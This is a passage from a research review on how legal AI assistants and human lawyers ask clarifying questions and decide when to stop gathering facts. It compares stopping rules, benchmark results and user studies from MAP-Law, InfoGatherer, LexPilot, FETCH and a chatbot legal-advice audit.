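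The 100% coverage is therefore evidence that MAP-Law can find relevant law, but not that it can gather facts. The program matches texts to elements mainly by shared characters, so a statute about lawful grounds might count towards the lawful grounds element even if nobody has asked what the employer's reason was. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading coverage as legal correctness.

### InfoGatherer: measuring what is still undecided

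*InfoGatherer* (Taranukhin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that tracks how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer. The program uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave belief undecided between several answers. With ordinary probabilities, it would give "valid" and "defective" 50% each whether it had no evidence about the tenant's notice or strong evidence on both sides.

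Suppose the tenant's first message puts 0.3 of the belief on "defective" and leaves 0.7 undecided. The program splits the undecided part equally, so its confidence in "defective" is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. This is below the 0.85 needed to stop, so the program asks when she moved in. Suppose she says three years ago, and this answer by itself puts 0.9 on "defective" and leaves 0.1 undecided. When the program combines the two, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of the belief remains undecided and 0.93 is on "defective". Confidence rises to 0.93 + 0.035 = 0.965, and the program gives its answer.

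If she says eight months ago, her answer puts 0.9 on "valid" and contradicts the earlier evidence. The program treats the contradictory part, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, as undecided. Confidence in "valid" is then only 0.80, so the program asks another question. The standard Dempster–Shafer rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, which would give a confidence of 0.91 and end the questioning. InfoGatherer's rule reduces the risk of a premature answer but adds some questions.

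InfoGatherer has a language model read legal documents and build a network of the facts that bear on each answer. To choose a question, it predicts how the possible replies about each fact it hasn't asked about would change its estimate of which answer is right. It first picks the fact expected to most reduce the undecided part of that estimate. Once that part is small, it picks the fact that best separates the remaining answers. Unlike a value-of-information calculation, this method ignores how much harm each mistake would do.

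Taranukhin and colleagues tested it on 211 multiple-choice questions from US bar exams, after removing some facts from each question and giving them to a simulated client. Both models in the table are old.

| Method | gpt-5-nano: correct | Turns | Qwen3 32B: correct | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask or answer | 17.1% | 2.6 | 15.4% | 2.2 |
| MediQ (the model states its confidence) | 27.2% | 9.4 | 25.7% | 8.9 |
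| Uncertainty of Thoughts (the model plans ahead) | 32.8% | 4.9 | 60.8% | 5.1 |
| InfoGatherer with ordinary probabilities | 61.3% | 6.2 | 57.9% | 5.7 |
| InfoGatherer | 66.5% | 5.9 | 64.3% | 5.4 |

The simple prompt is a weak baseline because it scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Exam writers design wrong options to tempt people who overlook a fact, so a model that answers early may choose one. With Qwen3, InfoGatherer answered only about seven more of the 211 questions correctly than Uncertainty of Thoughts did, which could be chance.

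Retrieved documents shortened the interviews, which averaged 5.9 turns with them and 8.2 when gpt-5-nano wrote its own reference text instead. Accuracy was similar, at 64.1% with the self-written text.

InfoGatherer gives no answer if it hasn't reached the 0.85 threshold after 15 turns. A client who answers 15 questions and gets no advice has experienced both over-questioning and early termination. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases from wrong answers.

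### Questions with ready-made answers

*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first asks where the user lives. It then asks for any important facts missing from the user's question, offering multiple-choice options, and repeats this until it judges the information complete. The model that writes the advice needs no further training, but two helper models do. One detects whether facts are missing, and the other predicts which ones, using a network of facts and rules taken from past cases.

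Options make a question easier to answer and can show the tenant that the 12-month mark matters. But the system requires her to pick one, so if the options are "less than a year" and "more than a year", she can't mention that her partner joined the lease last spring.

In a blind comparison, 100 users rated the system's accuracy 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o, now an old model, and 90% preferred it. These ratings are weak evidence that the advice was right, because few laypeople can check legal advice. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiment with 180 people making everyday decisions, clarifying questions raised satisfaction, but participants spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They accepted errors most readily on the points the questions had covered. A tenant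 might likewise trust a wrong statement about the 12-month rule because the model had asked for her move-in date.

### Choosing how to ask

A client may also hide a fact on purpose. In *RPS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose a questioning style for each turn and left the language model that writes the questions unchanged. The four styles are open questions, precise questions, checks on details, and confrontational questions about gaps in the client's story. The simulated clients are defendants in Chinese criminal cases who conceal unfavourable facts unless the lawyer asks about them directly.

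After ten rounds, the network's choices scored higher than any single style. Having a language model invent a new strategy each turn worked less well than using the fixed styles, which came from guides to legal interviewing. The score is the average similarity between each piece of information the lawyer obtained and the closest true fact, so it doesn't measure how many facts the lawyer found. A lawyer who obtained the same true fact ten times could score as well as one who obtained ten different facts.

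The table compares the four systems. The third column is mostly inference from their designs.

| System | Main target | Effect on the opposite failure | Did the researchers measure that effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Law | Stopping before every element has support | May ask about elements that can't change the advice | No, they counted rounds but not questions to clients |
| InfoGatherer | Premature answers | Contradictory evidence leads to more questions | Partly, through average turns |
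| Intelligent Legal Assistant | Premature answers | May ask too much, as it continues until it judges the facts complete | No |
| RPS | Facts that the client conceals | Always asks ten questions | No |

### Comparing the stopping rules

A fixed question limit is simple and guarantees that the interview ends, but it isn't based on how much information is missing. In DLawBench, Zhang and colleagues tell the model how many turns it has, yet even GPT-5.5 left many of the experts' questions unasked. Raising the limit may not help much. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and users could answer a smaller share of them. Even a perfect limit for each case wouldn't solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues found that models chose the right facts only marginally more often when told how many were missing. A generous limit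 is still a useful safeguard, and in the same study a cap of ten turns made no significant difference to how often models obtained enough information.

Asking one question per turn sets the pace of the interview but doesn't determine when it ends. Zhang and colleagues adopted this rule in LexPilot to avoid aggressive questioning and get clearer replies. It also lets each answer guide the next question. However, six missing facts take six turns, even if some are closely linked and could be asked for together.

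A coverage threshold adapts to the case, but it treats all elements as equally important. With an 85% threshold, a case with seven elements can pass with one missing, even if that element decides the outcome. Requiring support for every decisive element would be safer than requiring it for a percentage of all elements.

A single confidence threshold can't suit every case, because the certainty an adviser needs depends on the stakes. With the invented figures from the first tenant example, the adviser should stop asking questions at about 94% confidence, so InfoGatherer's 85% threshold would be too low for that tenant's eviction.

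None of these studies fairly compares a fixed limit with a coverage threshold. A better test would use the same model and clients for both, then count premature answers and unnecessary questions. If either rule ended the questioning with facts still missing, the model should give conditional advice, which would be more useful than abstaining.

### Issues that are not on the list

The main objection to a list of elements is that it can't include a problem nobody expected. Suppose the tenant complained to the city about mould a month before the notice arrived. The eviction might then be unlawful retaliation, but a program that lists only the conditions of the Tenant Protection Act could reach 100% coverage and stop without ever asking about complaints. InfoGatherer has a similar weakness, because it assumes the right answer is among those it started with.

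Cheng and colleagues reply that the list has to come from expert templates, local rules or a separate program that spots legal issues. They also wrote a prompt that generates a list from the client's question, but left it out of their main experiments. That prompt wouldn't help this tenant unless her first message mentioned the mould. A stronger argument for lists is that a lawyer can see which elements the program checked and add a missing one for future clients, whereas an unaided model leaves no such record when it omits one.

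Open questions could also help. RPS offers weak support for this, because in cases with more factual detail, open questions scored poorly at first but overtook the other single styles in later rounds. A system could start with "What has happened between you and your landlord over the past few months?" and finish with "Is there anything else I should know?", adding elements to its list if the answers raise a new issue. The tenant would have to answer two more questions, and she might still not think of the mould. Asking directly whether she had complained about the flat would be more reliable, but the system would ask this only if someone had put retaliation on its list.

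## Evidence from lawyers, lay users and legal aid services

Researchers decide in advance what a simulated client will hold back, so only studies of real users can show how often they leave out a fact like the tenant's mould complaint.

### What people leave out

Before building LexPilot, Zhang and colleagues ran a small writing study. They chose 50 Chinese civil judgments that each depended on two points of dispute, and two legal experts marked the key fact for each point. Sixteen undergraduates, eight of them law students, read the plaintiff's claims and the facts of each case for two minutes. They then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff.

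| Consultations that included | Lay students | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Both key facts | 224 | 317 |
| One key fact | 97 | 59 |
| Neither key fact | 79 | 24 |
| Share of all key facts included | 68.1% | 86.6% |

The lay students left out at least one key fact in 44% of their consultations and the law students in 21%. The lay students' messages were only about 10% shorter, so length explains little of the gap.

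The study covered 800 consultations, but each group had only eight writers, so one careless writer accounts for an eighth of the group's total. Zhang and colleagues report results only by group, so the variation among writers is unknown. If the standard deviation among writers in each group were 10 percentage points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 29 points. If it were 20 points, the range would run from just below zero to 40. The study is therefore decent evidence that people without legal training often omit decisive facts, but it doesn't show precisely how much legal training helps.

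The 44% is also an uncertain estimate for the public. Real clients don't have to memorise their own case, so they may forget less. But the students read facts that a court had already selected, and they had nothing to be embarrassed about. They also spent only about six minutes on each case, including the reading. Every case had two key facts, and clients with more would have more chances to leave one out. If 44% is right, Claude Opus 5's error rates in LexPilot would mean about 72 premature answers and 217 over-asked clients per 1,000.

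The lay students also left out both key facts more often than chance would predict. If they had omitted each fact independently, about 41 of their consultations would have lacked both, but 79 did. When one key fact was missing, the other was missing too 62% of the time, compared with 32% overall. A few weak writers or difficult cases could explain this. Either way, a model that finds one gap should check for another, and the models tested on Huang and colleagues' puzzles did this badly.

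### What lawyers miss

Recordings of real interviews suggest that lawyers are worse at gathering facts than one would expect from simulated tests such as LeCoDe, which tend to use human lawyers as the standard.

For *The Value of Experience in Legal Competence*, Sherr filmed 143 first interviews between new clients and solicitors or trainees in the 1990s. An experienced trainer rated each interview on a seven-point scale with "average" in the middle. The lawyers nearly always identified the right area of law, with below-average ratings in only 2.9% of interviews. They did worse on the facts, with below-average ratings in 31.4% of interviews for the events behind the problem, 36.3% for witnesses and 38.2% for the other people involved. About three-quarters of the lawyers never had the client confirm their understanding of the facts, and 85.4% didn't ask whether the client wanted to discuss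 anything else.

These ratings can't be compared directly with a model's fact recall because they don't count missing facts. The lawyers could also get some of the missing information in a later meeting or letter. Still, a model that misses a witness may be doing no worse than many of the solicitors did.

The lawyers' interviewing techniques and their handling of the interview's basic tasks did not improve measurably with years in practice. Solicitors with 11 to 20 years' experience were more satisfied with their own performance than those with two to five. They were also better at classifying the problem, and perhaps at finding out what had happened, but no better on the other ten kinds of information.

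Sherr found that most of the newer lawyers had learned to interview by sitting in on other people's interviews, and none reported that a senior colleague had watched their first interview and given feedback. Supervised fine-tuning also works by imitation. A model trained on these interviews would learn to skip the final "Is there anything else?", and a developer couldn't fix this just by choosing transcripts from senior lawyers. This may partly explain why training on real transcripts helped less in LeCoDe than training on questions written for each key fact. The model would be unlikely to learn repeated greetings, though, since 38.3% of the lawyers didn't greet the client.

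Lawyers also give advice too soon. Smith (2016), in *Drinking from a Firehose*, recorded 63 consultations at a free family law clinic in Utah and analysed four of them closely. She chose these four partly because the advice was correct and fairly complete. The lawyers had practised for five to 18 years, but they began advising within a few minutes, sometimes before they had the facts they needed to be sure the advice applied. Four selected consultations can't show how often this happens, but they show that good specialists do it under time pressure.

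At the clinic, an expert reviewed each recording within two weeks and, if necessary, contacted the client again to add to the advice. A chat service could copy this safeguard.

The clients in Smith's recordings often tried to tell their story while the lawyer asked yes-or-no questions. LeCoDe's simulated client does almost the opposite and volunteers little. A model trained or tested only on such clients is never trained or tested on picking out the one useful date in a long account of a marriage.

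### How lawyers judge chatbots' questions

*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops held in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, with 20 legal experts, mostly in the United States. The experts chose from 33 realistic questions, many adapted from a Reddit forum, and discussed how a chatbot should reply. Most preferred that it give relevant information without a definite judgement. "So many facts are missing," one said. The most heavily discussed idea was to let the chatbot ask follow-up questions, as a law office does in a first call. Two participants warned against asking for a lot of personal information, because the conversation would not be confidential.

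At the time, OpenAI's models tended to refuse detailed legal advice, so the researchers had to write some of the more specific sample replies themselves. That has changed. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built a test from 65 US court cases about people who gave legal help without a licence. Each conversation describes the victim's situation in the first person, then makes three requests for help that the court had reserved for lawyers, such as drafting a document. The team sent these to 23 general chat models released between 2023 and 2026. A language model labelled 58.4% of the 26,910 replies as containing legal advice, as opposed to general information, and newer models gave such advice more often.

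Four lawyers, one specialising in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury, each read ten of the conversations alongside the original court cases. They answered open questions about whether the models got the law right and whether the service met professional standards. In all three fields, they found that the models failed to ask for facts needed for a sound analysis. In a car accident case, for example, two models didn't ask about neurological injuries. One lawyer explained that clients "just focus on broken bones" or whatever seems most serious to them.

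The lawyers also criticised the models for accepting the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, several models suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about the owner's finances, because delaying the sale may be pointless unless the owner can use the time, such as by selling the house at a better price. The bonus dispute in DLawBench shows a similar error.

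The audit's findings match those of LexPilot's pilot study, in which models rarely pointed out that facts were missing, but seem to conflict with those of its main test, where over-asking was the more common error. The instructions probably explain the difference, since models in the main test were told to look for missing facts, whereas users in the audit simply asked for help.

Escher and colleagues didn't count unasked questions, so the audit gives no rate of premature answers. The two personal injury lawyers may also have read the same ten conversations, which would leave only 30 different ones. All the user's messages were scripted, so if a model had asked about head injuries, the user would have ignored the question and moved on to the next request. The audit therefore can't show what a model would have done with the answer. The lawyers also had no human interviews to compare with the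 models' conversations, and Sherr's results suggest they would have found gaps in human interviews too.

### When the question is the risk

The immigration lawyer was concerned about a model asking for too much. It had offered to fill in a form and asked the user about overstaying a visa, arrests and earlier removals from the country. The lawyer thought a chatbot shouldn't offer this without clear protection for such sensitive information. This came up in only one of the conversations the lawyers read, but a text search found six other models asking whether the user or a relative had been deported before.

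In their introduction, Escher and colleagues describe some of the information that chatbots request as unnecessary for the advice. But the quoted lawyer's objection is about confidentiality, not relevance. An earlier removal can decide an immigration case, so asking about it would not normally be excessive, though typing the answer into a chat window may be dangerous.

Conditional advice is safer here, as in the subletting example, whereas asking more or fewer questions doesn't solve the problem. A model could say, "If you have ever overstayed a visa or had a removal order, applying could bring you to the authorities' attention, so see an immigration lawyer before you file anything. You don't need to tell me whether this applies to you." But this reply would lose marks for fact recall in LeCoDe. LexPilot and DLawBench don't penalize risky questions, so a model trained to do well on these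 tests would learn to ask them.

### Follow-up questions in a referral service

*On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) is the closest study of questions in a working legal service. It examines FETCH, a system that sorts people's descriptions of their problems into legal categories so that the Oregon state bar can refer them to a suitable lawyer. A wrong referral may only waste a consultation, but Steenhuis (2025) points out that it can also lead to someone losing their home or custody of a child. FETCH uses three inexpensive language models to suggest follow-up questions and a fourth to combine their suggestions.

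Seven employees of the Oregon State Bar tried an early version and complained about legal jargon, duplicate questions, and questions that the applicant had already answered. Steenhuis and Harvey then added instructions and examples to the prompt, including a reminder to check for existing answers. A model judge passed 89.9% of the resulting question sets, up from 83.9% with the previous prompt. However, an experienced lawyer preferred the previous prompt's questions 79 times and the new ones 64 times, and said that most of the time she liked neither. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the improvement measured by the model judge. Switching to GPT-5, a more capable model that is now old, pleased the staff more than any change of wording, at an estimated extra cost of $300 a year.

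To test whether the questions helped, Steenhuis and Harvey used 200 synthetic scenarios, each with a hidden fact that should change the category. In one, a person has hurt their knee, and the hidden fact is that it happened while they were stocking shelves at work, which makes it a workers' compensation case. Another model judged that the hidden fact would answer at least one of FETCH's questions in 138 scenarios (69%).

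The results varied widely by subject. FETCH's questions reached the hidden fact in all 20 drink-driving scenarios but in only two of the 20 about domestic violence. Someone who asks how to separate from a partner may not mention that the partner has cut off access to their bank account, and FETCH's questions would rarely reveal it. Specialists recommend screening for abuse in every family law case, so a fixed set of questions would be safer here than relying on the model to generate them.

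FETCH sometimes asked a useful question but didn't use the answer when choosing a category. The hidden fact came out in 138 of the 200 scenarios, but only 90 ended in the category that it called for (65% of the 138 and 45% of all 200). Steenhuis and Harvey emphasise a more favourable comparison, in which the answers corrected 18 wrong classifications and made only four right ones wrong. But they also count 26 unchanged classifications as "still correct". At least ten of these must be injury cases in which the new fact should have changed the category, and they list those same cases as failures elsewhere.

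Steenhuis and Harvey don't report how many questions each applicant would face, so the 69% is hard to judge, because a system could raise it just by asking more. The tool described in *Getting in the Door* (2024), which checks whether people qualify for legal aid, asks at most ten follow-up questions. It also gives each applicant the legal aid programme's website and phone number along with the decision, so someone who is wrongly refused can still contact the programme.

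### How much questioning people accept

Clients seem to tolerate a lot of questioning from a lawyer in person. Sherr's interviews lasted 38.6 minutes on average, and the longest took 140, yet clients rated the way the lawyer spoke to them at 6.7 out of 7. These clients had made an appointment, agreed to be filmed and filled in the form straight after the interview, whereas a person typing on a phone can leave much more easily.

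High satisfaction is also poor evidence that the adviser asked enough questions. Clients notice when someone interrupts them or repeats a question, but they can't tell when the adviser has left a question out. Clients in Sherr's study were just as happy with trainees as with qualified solicitors, and happier than the expert ratings justified. At Smith's clinic, where lawyers sometimes advised too early, 98.8% of clients said that the interviewer had listened somewhat or very well.

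In online tools, the wording of questions may matter as much as their number. Steenhuis and Harvey cite a usability study of a family court's triage tool, whose users struggled with legal terms and couldn't see why it asked about sensitive subjects. Some hesitated or lost interest. Stanford Law School likewise warns that confusing questions and long delays can discourage people from pursuing their rights, though this is opinion, not measurement. Explaining why a question is asked would help with part of this, for example, "When did you move in? You may have more protection after 12 months." None of these sources measures how many people leave after each additional question.

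### Harm from unasked questions

The court cases behind the audit describe harm, including deportations and lost homes, caused by bad help from unlicensed people, not chatbots. The four lawyers' statements about chatbots are predictions. Escher and colleagues also mention evidence that people who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. Those people may have had weaker cases to begin with, and the finding doesn't distinguish the effect of missing facts from that of other faults in the documents.

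Chatbot errors such as citing decisions that don't exist are easy to document, because a judge or an opponent looks up the citation. Escher and colleagues cite a database of court cases involving these and other AI hallucinations, which had reached 2,199 entries by October 2026. A chatbot's failure to ask a question is harder to notice. A tenant who gives up a protected flat has no reason to suspect that the chatbot should have asked when she moved in, so court records would understate this kind of harm even if it were common.

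### What lawyers' reviews could add to fine-tuning experiments

None of these studies compares a model before and after fine-tuning on consultations. The audit used general chat models, and FETCH relies on general models with special prompts. The closest comparison is in the audit, where Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped legal advice from the hazards listed in the principles it publishes for its models. The timing suggests that a developer's choices can strongly affect how readily a model gives advice, but the two models also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether either one asked enough questions first.

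With two changes, the audit's method would suit a fine-tuning experiment. The client would have to answer the model's questions, and the lawyers would have to read conversations from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which model produced each one. The lawyers could then mark each fact they would have asked for and each question they would have left out.
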